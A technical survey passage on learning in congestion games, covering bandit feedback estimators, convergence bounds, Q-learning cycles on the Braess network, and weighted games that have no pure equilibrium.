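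At a mixed equilibrium, neither road has such an advantage to offset the noise. If both drivers take A with probability one half, the two roads have the same expected cost, but their actual costs differ by 1 in every round. Even if a driver sees both costs, one update with a step size of 0.1 moves their probability of taking A from 0.5 to about 0.525 or 0.475, which is outside any narrower neighbourhood of 0.5.

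That is essentially the whole proof of instability. It shows that play leaves a small enough neighbourhood, but not that it stays away. In the two-driver game, play stays away because the saddle pushes the drivers further apart. The positive half of the theorem does not cover every congestion game, since some have no strict equilibrium. With three drivers on two identical roads, every pure equilibrium has loads of 2 and 1, and either driver on the busier road could switch at no loss.

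### Estimating roads instead of routes

Trying every route is impractical on a large network. A chain of 19 links, each with two parallel roads, has 38 roads but $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ routes. A driver who picks routes uniformly at random tries any particular one about once in half a million rounds, and must multiply its observed cost by 524,288 to get an unbiased estimate.

With semi-bandit feedback, a driver can instead estimate the cost of each road. The driver takes each road with probability ½, so it only has to double the delays it observes. *Taming the Exponential Action Set* compares the average squared estimates under the two methods, which determine the regret of exponential weights. Suppose every route uses $k$ of the $m$ roads and each road costs 1. If the driver chooses routes uniformly, the average is about $k^2$ times the number of routes when it estimates whole routes, and at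 most $k+km$ when it estimates roads. On the chain, these values are about 189 million and 741.

That method gives each player regret of order $km\sqrt T$ against any opponents, but its convergence theorem applies only when players have full feedback and start near a strict equilibrium.

*Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* combines estimates for individual roads with gradient descent. Each player stores only the probability $x_e$ of using each road $e$. These probabilities must describe a possible flow, so those on the roads out of the starting point sum to 1, and at each later junction the probabilities going in and out must match. In each round the player

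1. finds a small set of routes whose probabilities add up to the stored $x_e$ on every road, and draws one;
2. divides the delay on each road it used by $x_e$, and estimates zero for the other roads;
3. subtracts the step size times these estimates from $x$, then moves to the nearest possible flow that gives each usable road at least a probability $\mu_t$.

By Carathéodory's theorem, $m+1$ routes are always enough for the first step. For example, on a chain of two links, a player might have probabilities 0.7 for road $a$ and 0.3 for $a'$ on the first link, and 0.4 for $b$ and 0.6 for $b'$ on the second. The player finds the road with the smallest probability, $a'$, and gives the route $a'b$ a probability of 0.3. This leaves 0.7 on $a$, 0.1 on $b$ and 0.6 on $b'$. The player then gives $ab$ a probability of 0.1 and $ab'$ the remaining 0.6.

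The slope of the expected potential with respect to $x_e$ equals the expected cost of road $e$ to that player. So when everyone uses the rule, their joint update is a noisy gradient descent step on the expected potential. Play approaches points where no small shift in one player's probabilities would lower the expected potential. These points are Nash equilibria, though they can be mixed.

### When players see only the total

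A driver who sees only the total travel time cannot tell from one trip how long each road took, but can compare trips. On the two-link chain, suppose $ab$ takes 5 minutes, $a'b$ takes 7 and $ab'$ takes 6. If traffic has not changed, $a'b'$ must take $7+6-5=8$ minutes, so the driver does not need to try it.

*Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* builds on this idea. Before play starts, each player finds a "barycentric spanner", a small set of routes from which it can form every other route by adding and subtracting multiples of them. Limits on the size of the multiples keep errors from growing too much. For the 19-link chain, a spanner needs only 20 routes. The player takes each of these routes with at least a minimum probability, and estimates the cost of each road from the total costs and how often it takes different roads together. The calculations can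 take exponential time in general congestion games, but they take polynomial time in road networks without cycles.

*Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cui, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives an earlier solution, in which players hold their strategies fixed for a batch of rounds. Each player then estimates costs from the batch, finds the best choice under these estimates and moves part of the way towards it, while reserving some probability for exploration. This was the first such rule without central control whose bound on the number of rounds needed did not depend on the number of routes. Each update still takes time proportional to the number of routes, and the rule does not guarantee low regret for an individual player.

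The table gives the order of the proved bounds for $n$ players and $m$ resources, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Source | What a player sees | Regret against any opponents | Rounds to a gap of ε | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Cost of each resource used | No guarantee | $n^{12}m^9/\varepsilon^6$ | Average gap over rounds |
| Cui and colleagues | Total cost | No guarantee | $n^{12}m^{12}/\varepsilon^6$ | Average gap over rounds |
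| *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* | Cost of each resource used | $m^2T^{4/5}$ | $n^{6.5}m^7/\varepsilon^5$ | Average gap over rounds |
| *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* | Total cost | $m^{5.5}T^{4/5}$ | $n^{13.5}m^{13}/\varepsilon^5$ | Average gap over rounds |
| Michou and colleagues | Cost and load of each resource used | Can grow in proportion to $T$ | Polynomial in $n$ and $m$, times $1/\varepsilon^3$ | Expected gap in every round |

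The bound in the third row holds when players know $n$ and $m$ and set their steps accordingly. Otherwise, the bound is $n^{7.5}m^{12.5}/\varepsilon^5$. The powers in the fourth row vary within the source, from 13 to 13.5 for $n$ and from 9 to 13 for $m$.

### Do such large powers mean anything?

These bounds are useless as forecasts of waiting time. With ten players, 20 resources, ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the bound in the third row is about $4\times10^{20}$ rounds. A computer that played a billion rounds per second would need almost 13,000 years to reach it. The bound in the fourth row is about $10^{15}$ times larger. Even for two drivers and two roads, the two bounds are about 1.2 billion and 9.5 trillion rounds.

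To be 90% sure that a randomly chosen round has a gap of at most 0.1, the players need an average gap of 0.01, which multiplies the bounds in the third and fourth rows by 100,000.

The powers are smaller in the bound on the gap itself. For the third row, the average gap after $T$ rounds is at most of order $n^{1.3}m^{1.4}T^{-1/5}$. Setting this bound equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $T$ raises $n^{1.3}m^{1.4}/\varepsilon$ to the fifth power. If a better proof gave a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ with the same dependence on $n$ and $m$, the number of rounds would fall to order $n^{2.6}m^{2.8}/\varepsilon^2$.

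Experiments suggest that the theorem's bound could be improved. In simulations of two players on a chain with $2^{19}$ routes, *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* reports a gap that fell at about $t^{-1/2}$. The simulations don't test the theorem directly, because they measured the gap of the average strategies instead of the average gap. However, the gap in the final round was also small.

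On networks of moderate size, the polynomial bounds in the third and fourth rows are larger than an exponential one. Cui and colleagues list an older method that uses only total costs and needs $Anm/\varepsilon^6$ rounds, where $A$ is the number of routes. For two players on the 19-link chain and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about $4\times10^{13}$ rounds, compared with $10^{18}$ for the third row and $4\times10^{29}$ for the fourth. With constants again set to 1, the third row's bound becomes smaller than the older method's at about 40 links, and the fourth row's at about 101.

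The older method would be unusable long before then, because it stores a probability for every route, and a chain of 40 links has about a trillion routes. The gradient method stores 80 numbers for the same chain, so its clearest practical advantage is that it needs little computation in each round. The theorems also show that hidden costs do not by themselves force the number of rounds to grow with the number of routes, which is useful to know even if the powers in their bounds are far from the true ones.

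Lack of coordination may be part of the reason independent players still need so many rounds. When a central planner sees everyone's costs and assigns their choices, Cui and colleagues' algorithm needs only about $nm^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds with semi-bandit feedback. For two drivers and two roads, that is about 800 rounds at ε = 0.1. None of these results shows that independent players must be so much slower.

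### A penalty for disagreement

Only the last row of the table limits the gap in every round. Michou and colleagues obtain this guarantee by changing the function that the players descend. Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s vector of resource probabilities and $\bar x$ the average of all the players' vectors. They add a penalty to the expected potential:

$$F(x)=\Psi(x)+\frac\rho2\sum_i\|x_i-\bar x\|^2$$

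In the two-driver game, let the drivers take A with probabilities $\tfrac12+a$ and $\tfrac12+b$. The expected potential is $\tfrac52+2ab$ and the penalty is $\tfrac\rho2(a-b)^2$, so

$$F=\tfrac52+\tfrac12(a+b)^2+\tfrac12(\rho-1)(a-b)^2$$

When $\rho$ is above 1, both squares have positive coefficients and the saddle point becomes a minimum. The penalty and its slope are zero whenever the players agree, so the minimum is still an equilibrium of the original game.

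The same construction works in every game where all players have the same choices and each resource's cost strictly rises with load. Let $\delta_e$ and $\Delta_e$ be the smallest and largest increases in the cost of resource $e$ when one more player joins. The function $F$ is strongly convex if

$$\rho>\max_e\Bigl\{\delta_e+\frac n2(\Delta_e-\delta_e)\Bigr\}$$

For linear costs, $\rho$ need only exceed the steepest slope.

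The penalty depends on the other players' probabilities, which players don't observe. They estimate them from loads, again dividing by the probability of their own choice, so the method needs loads as well as costs. Suppose driver 1 takes A with probability 0.25. When driver 1 takes A and finds driver 2 there, it estimates four other drivers on A. In all other rounds it estimates none. If driver 2 takes A half the time, the estimate is 4 in one eighth of rounds and averages ½, which is driver 2's probability of taking A. Players must also know how many players there are, and enough about the costs to choose $\rho$ and the step sizes.

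Each player then moves down the estimated slope of $F$ with steps proportional to $1/t$ and mixes in exploration proportional to $t^{-1/3}$. Because $F$ is strongly convex, the average update from any point removes a fraction of the remaining distance to the unique minimum, but noise and exploration add new errors. More exploration reduces the noise but takes play further from the minimum, and $t^{-1/3}$ balances the two effects. The expected squared distance from equilibrium shrinks as $t^{-2/3}$, and the expected gap as $t^{-1/3}$. Play also converges to the equilibrium with probability 1.

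This is consistent with the instability theorem of Giannou and colleagues, which concerns FTRL with estimates of the game's own costs. Here, the penalty also pulls players back towards the mixed equilibrium. Noise can still push play out of a small neighbourhood, but play returns, and later steps are too small to move it far.

The rate of $t^{-1/3}$ cannot improve under this exploration schedule. Michou and colleagues give an example with two roads, one of which costs at least 2 more than the other whatever the players do. If exploration starts at full strength, it alone keeps the gap at $t^{-1/3}$ or more, so the gap takes at least a million rounds to fall to 0.01, even though the right choice is obvious. The proved upper bound is far larger. For the two-driver game with $\rho=2$, uniform exploration and the same starting strength, the constants in the proof give a gap of at most about $144\,t^{-1/3}$.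 This bound takes about 3 billion rounds to fall to 0.1, and it is uninformative until about round 3 million, since no gap in this game can exceed 1.

The size of the penalty determines how much a player can lose against opponents who do not use the same rule. If driver 2 always takes A, driver 1's probability of taking A converges to $1-1/\rho$, and its regret grows by that amount per round. With $\rho=2$, driver 1 shares A with driver 2 half the time for no benefit. If everyone uses the rule, expected regret is at most of order $T^{2/3}$. Michou and colleagues suggest that players drop the penalty once their regret exceeds a threshold of that order, but do not prove a guarantee for this version.

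Even when learning works as intended, the two drivers average a cost of 1.5 each instead of 1. The relative loss is much smaller when many players share each resource. If 100 drivers choose between two roads whose costs equal their loads, each has an expected cost of 50.5 at the symmetric equilibrium, compared with 50 when they split evenly.

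## Reinforcement rules and Q-learning

The methods in the previous section use each observed cost to estimate what every choice would have cost. Under simpler rules that skip this step, a player either repeats a choice more often if it went well, or keeps one running estimate per choice and usually picks the best. Several of these rules decrease the potential of a congestion game on average. But a single run can get stuck on a bad choice, and if players rarely update their estimates, the whole population can cycle.

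### Repeating what was rewarded

Under linear reward-inaction, a player shifts its probabilities towards whatever it has just done, and shifts them further when the result was good. Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar analysed the rule in games in 1994. It needs rewards between 0 and 1, so a cost of $c$ becomes a reward of $\gamma=1-c/M$, where $M$ is an upper bound on costs. After making choice $k$, the player sets

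$$p_k\leftarrow p_k+b\gamma(1-p_k),\qquad p_j\leftarrow p_j-b\gamma p_j\quad(j\ne k)$$

with a step size $b$ between 0 and 1. Take the two drivers who pay 1 alone and 2 when sharing, with $M=4$ and $b=0.1$. A driver who takes A with probability 0.5 and finds it empty gets a reward of ¾ and raises that probability to 0.5375. If the other driver is there too, the reward is ½ and the probability still rises, to 0.525. The rule never moves a player away from what it did. The cheaper road gains only because it pulls harder.

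To find the average motion, add up the cases. The player makes choice $k$ with probability $p_k$ and any other choice $j$ with probability $p_j$, so the expected change in $p_k$ is

$$b\,p_k(1-p_k)\gamma_k-b\sum_{j\ne k}p_j\,p_k\gamma_j=\frac bM\,p_k(\hat c-c_k)$$

where $\gamma_k$ is now the expected reward of choice $k$. This is the replicator equation again, with a time step of $b/M$. Phansalkar, Sastry and Thathachar (1994), in *Absolutely expedient algorithms for learning Nash equilibria*, study a wider class of such rules for players who know neither the payoff distributions nor one another's moves.

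Bournez and Cohen (2009), in *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms*, work out what this implies for congestion games. In their version, one randomly chosen player updates in each round. The expected potential $\Psi$ is linear in that player's probabilities, so its average change is exactly its slope times the average movement. If player $i$ gets the update with probability $\pi_i$, then

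$$\mathbb E[\Delta\Psi]=-\frac bM\sum_i\pi_i\sum_kp_{ik}(c_{ik}-\hat c_i)^2$$

For the plain rule, this holds at any step size, so the potential falls on average except at fixed points. As $b$ shrinks to zero, play over any fixed stretch of time follows the replicator equation.

Some of that equation's fixed points are not equilibria, and repeated collisions can lead the drivers to the one where both always take A. Suppose both drivers start by choosing each road with probability one half, with $M=4$ and a large step, $b=\tfrac12$. If both take A in the first round, each raises its probability of A to 0.625, which makes another collision more likely. Every further shared round on A cuts each driver's remaining probability of B by a quarter, which is fast enough that they may never separate. The chance that they share the same road in every round is about 1.7%. With $b=0.1$ the chance is still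 positive, but below one in a billion.

Bournez and Cohen point out that an earlier convergence theorem for a closely related rule is incorrect for this reason. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) also notes that a constant step size cannot rule out convergence to choices that are not an equilibrium. In the two-driver game, setting $M=2$ would solve the problem, because drivers who collide on a road would earn nothing and so would not reinforce that choice. This works only because a collision is the worst outcome in the game.

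The usual remedy is a small random disturbance. *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (2017) reports that a small enough disturbance rules out the bad resting points, though a guarantee of reaching a pure equilibrium still needs strong conditions on the payoffs. Bournez and Cohen also add a disturbance, and state that with steps of order $\varepsilon$, play reaches an approximate equilibrium, where no player can cut its cost by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, in an expected time of order $1/\varepsilon$. The constant in that bound must depend on the game. For example, if one driver chooses between two roads that cost 1 and $1+4\varepsilon$, reaching such an equilibrium means lowering the probability of taking the worse road from ½ to about ¼, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds with steps of order $\varepsilon$.

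### Roth–Erev learning

The economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed a similar rule in the 1990s to describe how people behave in laboratory games. A player keeps a weight $\theta_k$ for each choice, makes each choice with probability proportional to its weight, and adds the reward to the weight of the choice it made. If $S$ is the sum of the weights, a reward of $\gamma$ for choice $k$ raises $p_k$ by $\gamma(1-p_k)/(S+\gamma)$. For large $S$ this is linear reward-inaction with a step size of about $1/S$. Because $S$ grows with every reward, the steps shrink roughly as $1/t$ without a preset schedule.

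Such steps make it much harder for a driver to lock onto a bad choice. If both drivers keep meeting on A, each one's probability of trying B falls only as $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over all rounds is infinite, so each driver is certain to try B again eventually. Ed Hopkins and Martin Posch proved in 2005 that, with two players, the rule has zero probability of converging to a fixed point at which the linearised replicator equation is unstable.

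But the rule can be very slow, and its speed depends on the arbitrary choice of $M$. Suppose $M=4$ and the drivers have nearly settled on separate roads. The weight of a driver's own road grows by about ¾ per round. The other road's weight grows by ½ only when the driver takes it, which is rare, so it grows as $t^{2/3}$ and the probability of taking that road shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$. Making collisions ten times rarer therefore takes a thousand times as many rounds. With $M=2$, the probability would shrink as $1/t$, and ten times as many rounds would be enough. Yet changing $M$ only rescales the rewards and adds a constant to them, which leaves the game's incentives unchanged.

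### Q-learning with random exploration and with smoothed choice

Q-learning keeps an estimate of cost instead of a total of rewards. The general algorithm handles a sequence of situations, or states, but in a repeated congestion game there need be only one. After making choice $k$ at cost $c$, the player sets

$$Q_k\leftarrow Q_k+\alpha(c-Q_k)$$

and leaves its other estimates alone. The learning rate α determines how much the newest cost counts. If the estimate is 2 and the new cost is 1, it falls to 1.9 with $\alpha=0.1$ and to 1.3 with $\alpha=0.7$.

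The player then needs a way to turn estimates into choices. Under ε-greedy choice, it picks the option with the lowest estimated cost with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all options. Here ε is an exploration rate, not an equilibrium error. A greedy player can hardly play a mixed equilibrium, because the options it would mix between have equal costs, so it has no reason to randomise in the right proportions. Leslie and Collins (2005), in *Individual Q-learning in normal form games*, make the broader point that learners who choose by estimated values cannot in general play a Nash equilibrium, but can reach a smoothed version of one if their choices respond smoothly to those values.

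The standard smoothed choice sets $p_k$ proportional to $e^{-Q_k/\delta}$. A small δ means nearly greedy choice and a large δ nearly uniform choice. If every estimate moves towards its current expected cost at the same rate α, then differentiating $\ln p_k$ gives

$$\frac1{p_k}\frac{dp_k}{dt}=\frac\alpha\delta(\hat c-c_k)-\alpha\Bigl(\ln p_k-\sum_jp_j\ln p_j\Bigr)$$

The first term is the replicator equation. The second pulls the probabilities back towards uniform, much as discounting the past does in multiplicative weights. When all probabilities are positive, they stop changing only where each player's $p_k$ is proportional to $e^{-c_k/\delta}$, with costs computed from the other players' probabilities. Leslie and Collins call this a Nash distribution, and others call it a quantal response equilibrium.

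*Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) proves that this process always converges to a set of such perturbed equilibria in potential games, even if the players have different values of α and δ. The paper uses payoffs. In terms of costs, the expected potential minus $\sum_i\delta_iH_i$ falls during the process, where $H_i$ is the entropy of player $i$'s strategy, a measure of how evenly the player spreads its choices.

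For the two drivers, this subtraction can turn the potential's saddle into a minimum. With probabilities $\tfrac12+a$ and $\tfrac12+b$, the expected potential contributes $2ab$ and the entropy terms contribute about $2\delta(a^2+b^2)$. Along $a=-b$, where the potential curves downwards, the total is $(4\delta-2)a^2$. This is positive once δ exceeds ½, so drivers who explore that much never settle on different routes.

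| δ | Probabilities of taking A at the stable resting point | Average cost per driver |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Almost 1 and almost 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 and 0.007 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.855 and 0.145 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 or more | ½ and ½ | 1.50 |

If δ rises above ½ for a while after the drivers have separated, their choice probabilities drift back to one half. When δ falls again, the drivers separate again, perhaps the other way round. This is harmless here because the two pure equilibria have equal costs. In games where the costs differ, a temporary burst of exploration can move play from one equilibrium to another, where it stays after the exploration stops. Leonardos and Piliouras show that for any factor, however large, there are potential games in which such a burst multiplies every player's long-run payoff by at least that factor, and others in which it divides every player's payoff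 by at least that factor.

The equation assumes that all the estimates are updated at the same rate, but plain Q-learning updates only the estimate for the choice just made. Leslie and Collins correct for this by dividing each update by the probability of the choice, so that rarely used choices get larger corrections. *Individual Q-learning in normal form games* proves that this version converges with probability 1 in two-player zero-sum games and in two-player partnership games, where both players get the same payoff. *Convergent Multiple-Timescales Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Normal Form Games* (Leslie and Collins, 2002) had earlier obtained convergence in partnership games with any number of players, using quantities that adapt at two different speeds. The guarantees for uncorrected, independent Q-learners are much weaker. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic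 Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) describes convergence as limited to very restricted cases and the general many-player problem as open. Most of what researchers know about such learners in congestion games therefore comes from simulations.

### The Braess network

Many of these simulations use a network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. It has two congestible roads, where travel time equals the share of all drivers who use the road, and two fixed roads, where travel time is always 1. Drivers share the same start and destination and choose among three routes. "Up" takes a congestible road and then a fixed one. "Down" takes the other fixed road and then the other congestible one. "Cross" takes both congestible roads, joined by a shortcut that takes no time.

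With 100 drivers, let $u$ be the number of *other* drivers on up and $d$ the number of others on down. Everyone else crosses, and the costs to the remaining driver simplify to

| Route | Cost |
|---|---|
| Up | $2-d/100$ |
| Down | $2-u/100$ |
| Cross | $2-(u+d)/100$ |

Crossing is therefore never worse than either alternative, since it saves $u/100$ compared with up and $d/100$ compared with down. If everyone crosses, every trip takes 2. If half take up and half take down, every trip takes 1.5, but any one of them could then cross in 1.01. Without the shortcut, the even split would be an equilibrium, so adding a road with zero travel time makes everyone's trip a third longer, a result known as Braess's paradox.

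*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) calls the equilibrium at which all drivers cross unique. It is unique with a continuum of drivers, but not with 100. Suppose 99 drivers cross and one takes the up route. That driver's travel time is 2, and it would still be 2 if the driver went down or crossed. The other 99 each have a travel time of 1.99, which would become 2 on the up route and stay at 1.99 on the down route. Nobody can gain by switching, so this is also a pure equilibrium. So is every joint choice with at most one driver on the up route and at most one on the down route, which makes 10,101 equilibria in all. With two drivers on the up route, either could reduce its travel time by 0.01 by crossing.

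The extra equilibria hardly affect the cost, since the average cost per driver is at least 1.98 at all of them. They matter because in each one some driver is indifferent between routes. None of these equilibria is therefore strict, so the theorem of Giannou and colleagues that noisy learners stay near strict equilibria does not apply. When everyone crosses, all three routes cost the same, so any driver can switch without raising their own cost.

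In this network, play that is far from equilibrium can be much better for everyone. If all 100 drivers choose a route uniformly at random, the average expected cost is 1.56, close to the optimum. Smoothed learners with $\delta=0.1$ have a perturbed equilibrium in which each driver crosses with probability 0.69 and the average cost is about 1.74. By contrast, exploration only raised costs for the two drivers on two roads.

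### Cycles between equilibrium and cheaper play

Carissimo and colleagues simulated 100 Q-learners on this network for 100,000 rounds, with 40 runs for every setting. The learners explored at a constant rate of 1% and otherwise chose greedily. The average travel time repeatedly dropped suddenly from near 2 towards the optimum and then climbed back gradually. Carissimo and colleagues compare this with Edgeworth cycles, in which competing firms undercut each other step by step until one raises its price sharply.

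The savings are larger than exploration alone would produce because learners rely on outdated estimates. If 100 learners all preferred to cross and explored 1% of the time, on average only about 0.67 drivers would take up or down in any round, and crossing would cost about 1.993. But while a learner updates its estimate of the route it uses in almost every round, it tries each other route only about once in 300 rounds, and its estimate of that route stays the same in between.

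Suppose that 30 of the others are on up and 30 on down. A learner on up has a cost of 1.70. Crossing would lower this to 1.40, but the learner last crossed when everyone did, so its estimate for crossing is still 2.00 and it stays on up. Learners on up and learners on down also lower each other's costs. The arrangement lasts until the learners, one after another, discover through exploration that crossing now has a lower cost. Each one that returns to crossing raises the cost for the drivers still on up or down, which explains the gradual climb.

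The sudden drop happens only if many learners leave the shortcut at about the same time. One likely reason they do is that all those who cross in a given round incur the same cost. When everyone crosses, the three routes have almost equal costs. After a few rounds without explorers, every learner's estimate for crossing approaches 2.00 at the same time, and any learner with a slightly lower estimate for up or down will switch. If enough learners switch to both routes at once, they all find that the new routes have lower costs than they had estimated.

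Learners switch routes more slowly when the learning rate is lower. Carissimo and colleagues found short, lopsided cycles at $\alpha=0.7$ and long ones at $\alpha=0.01$, with long flat stretches near equilibrium. In the example with 30 drivers on each outer route, a learner with $\alpha=0.7$ that tries the shortcut once lowers its estimate from 2.00 to 1.58 and switches immediately. With $\alpha=0.01$, one trial lowers the estimate only to 1.994. The estimate takes 69 trials to fall below 1.70, or about 20,700 rounds at one trial per 300 rounds.

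Fast learning also reduced average travel times, which were lowest for α between about 0.6 and 0.8. Near equilibrium, crossing is faster by about 0.003 on average. Slow learners can detect this difference because they average over many rounds, but fast learners cannot, because a single explorer changes the travel time by 0.01 and most of that change goes straight into their estimates. The trend was similar whether estimates started at random or at values that made everyone cross in the first round, so even a population that starts at the equilibrium can leave it.

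To test the role of outdated estimates, Carissimo and colleagues let learners also update their estimates for the routes they did not use, at a separate rate β. When β equals α, all three estimates are equally up to date and the cycles disappear. This is consistent with the cost table, because the shortcut never looks worse than the alternatives to a driver who knows the current travel times on all routes. Travel times then rise towards 2, because the better-informed drivers no longer overlook the shortcut.

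Leonardos and Piliouras's theorem covers the Braess network, which is a congestion game, but it applies to a smooth learning process that updates every estimate at the same pace. The learners that cycle choose greedily and mostly update the estimate for the route they are already on, so their cycles do not contradict the theorem.

### Would a designer choose such a learner?

The lower travel times depend on everyone using a fast learning rate and ignoring information about other routes. The designer of a single learner has no reason to do either. Carissimo and colleagues model this choice as a game in which each designer picks a parameter once, aiming to minimize their learner's average travel time over the whole run.

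When all the others used $\alpha=0.6$, a single learner did best by switching to a very slow rate, around 0.01. A slow learner's estimates average over the whole cycle, and the shortcut has the lowest average cost, so it can keep taking the shortcut. When 30 of the others are on up and 30 on down, its cost is 1.40 and theirs is 1.70. If everyone else is slow, with α below about 0.05, a fast learner does better because it can respond to changes that the others take thousands of rounds to notice. Similarly, a learner did better by exploring more when the others explored little, and less when they explored a lot. Using information about unused routes always helped.

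Whatever value the population shared, a designer could do better with a different one. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that the parameter game has no symmetric pure equilibrium, meaning no single value that all designers would keep. Designers would abandon even the rates that produce the shortest travel times.

The evidence for this is reasonable but indirect. The experiments compare the deviating learner's cost with the population average in the same run, whereas an equilibrium test should compare it with the cost that learner would have had by conforming. A deviation that raises everyone else's cost could therefore look beneficial without lowering the deviator's own. One learner in 100 probably changes the average too little for this to overturn the larger gains, but it could matter near the point where slow and fast rates do about equally well. Carissimo and colleagues also say that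 designers would end up with a mixture of parameters and little or no improvement on the original equilibrium. That is plausible, but the experiments do not compute such a mixture. The closest test gave the other learners random rates averaging 0.5, and a slow rate remained the best response.

In *Learning Equilibria in Repeated Congestion Games* (AAMAS 2009), Tennenholtz and Zohar studied learning algorithms that are themselves in equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by switching to another algorithm, whatever the unknown cost functions are. They proved that such algorithms exist for repeated symmetric congestion games, where all players have the same choices, and that they can lead to an efficient outcome. For some asymmetric games, no such algorithms exist, even if inefficient outcomes are allowed.

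In the Braess network, which is symmetric, drivers could sustain an efficient outcome by punishing deviations. They split evenly between up and down, and if anyone crosses, everyone crosses for a while, so the deviator's travel time is 2 per round instead of 1.5. This requires players to notice a deviation and respond to it, which a Q-learner with a single state cannot do because it remembers only the travel times it has had on each route.

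An outside coordinator could also exploit the way Q-learners store their estimates. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025), each learner keeps a separate set of estimates for every signal it might receive. A recommender that can work out how each learner would respond to each signal chooses which signals to send. In simulations on the Braess network, this steered even large populations to the social optimum, and a larger set of signals gave the recommender more scope to steer them. The learners still choose for themselves, but the steering works only because they never learn that the signals contain no information about traffic. Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan suspect that no-regret learners could not be steered this way.

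### Fast and slow learners on the same network

If learning rates differ between groups, one group may bear most of the losses from learning. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) tested this with 200 Q-learners, half from each of two starting points. Each experiment lasted 10,000 rounds and ran with 40 random seeds. In one set of experiments, both groups had the same learning rate, which varied between experiments. In the other set, the average rate stayed at 0.2 while the ratio between the groups' rates varied from 5:1 (0.33 and 0.067) to 1:5.

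The experiments used a Braess network with two origins and a simplified map of the Amsterdam metro, where travellers go from the west and east of the city to Central station. The metro model has three stages: before the North–South line opened in 2018, with that line, and with a possible future connection from the west to Amstel station. The time on each link rises with crowding and would double if all 200 travellers used it. The next table gives the costs at equilibrium, before any learning.

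| Network | Total cost at equilibrium | Lowest possible total | Difference between the groups' average costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braess, without the shortcut | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Braess, with the shortcut | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Metro before the North–South line | 9,700 | 9,700 | 27.00 |
| Metro with the North–South line | 7,349 | 7,349 | 13.75 |
| Metro with the West–Amstel link | 6,648 | 6,648 | 4.52 |

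(The Braess totals match the classic network, where 200 drivers pay 1.5 or 2 each. The link costs printed for the version with two origins would already give an equilibrium total of 400 without the shortcut.)

In theory, both metro extensions save time and narrow the gap between the two groups. The results were less clear-cut with learning agents. On the Braess network with equal learning rates, total cost settled between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. With unequal rates, the faster-learning group had shorter trips throughout, although total cost was about the same.

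Michailidis and colleagues track efficiency over time with the price of learning, which is the expected total cost in each round divided by the lowest possible total. In the first two metro stages it eventually fell to 1 for every ratio of learning rates, but with the most unequal rates it stayed well above 1 for thousands of rounds. With the North–South line, when the eastern group learned faster, travellers from the west ended up with longer trips than at equilibrium. After the West–Amstel link opened, some populations with unequal learning rates never reached the equilibrium, and the price of learning settled above 1.

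These findings seem to conflict with those of Carissimo and colleagues, where a slow learner did best among fast ones. Exploration may explain much of the difference. Carissimo and colleagues kept exploration at 1% for 100,000 rounds, which gives even a slow learner more than 300 trials of each unused route. Michailidis and colleagues reduced exploration exponentially during a run one tenth as long. At a learning rate of 0.067, it takes about ten trials to remove half the error in an estimate, compared with two at 0.33. Slow learners may therefore still have had poor estimates when exploration ended, and a greedy learner that has stopped exploring never revisits a route it wrongly estimates to be slow. If so, part of the lasting inequality comes from the exploration schedule, and a longer period of exploration would reduce it. The groups also differed in size. A lone deviator can profit from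 the mistakes of 99 others, but half a population changes the traffic when it tries to exploit it.

Michailidis and colleagues interpret a fast learning rate as a sign of greater resources, such as better information or more time to adapt. But the studies they cite found that people in poorer neighbourhoods explore less and that people with more resources tolerate more risk. Both findings concern exploration, which the simulations kept the same for everyone. A closer test of their idea would give the two groups equal learning rates and let one explore less.

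## Weighted players, personal costs and changing states

Rosenthal's theorem assumes that every player adds the same amount to a resource's load and has the same cost for using it. It also assumes that a resource's cost depends only on its own load, and that players face the same game in every round. Real traffic often breaks these assumptions. A truck takes up more road than a car, and today's traffic can damage the road that drivers need tomorrow. When an assumption fails, the game may have no potential function, and sometimes no pure equilibrium either.

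### Players of unequal weight

In a weighted congestion game, each player has a weight, and the load of a resource is the total weight of its users. Libman and Orda gave the first example of such a game without a pure equilibrium in 2001, and Fotakis, Kontogiannis and Spirakis published another in 2005. Milchtaich (2015), in *Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games*, gives a version with simple cost functions. A car of weight 1 and a truck of weight 2 have the same origin and destination and can choose among four routes. With a load of $x$, the roads cost:

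| Road | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $\tfrac98x^2$ | 27 | 32 | $5x$ | $15x$ | $31x$ |

The north route uses roads 1 and 3, the south route uses 2 and 4, the zigzag uses 1, 5 and 4, and the direct route uses road 6. The truck always does best on the north or south route. When the truck is on either of those, the car does best on the zigzag or the direct route, so four joint choices remain.

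| Car's route | Truck takes north | Truck takes south |
|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | Car 30.125, truck 42.125 | Car 31.125, truck 42 |
| Direct | Car 31, truck 36.5 | Car 31, truck 37 |

From the top left cell, the truck saves 0.125 by moving south. The car then saves 0.125 by going direct, the truck saves 0.5 by returning north, and the car saves 0.875 by returning to the zigzag. At every joint choice, one player can save by moving, so there is no pure equilibrium.

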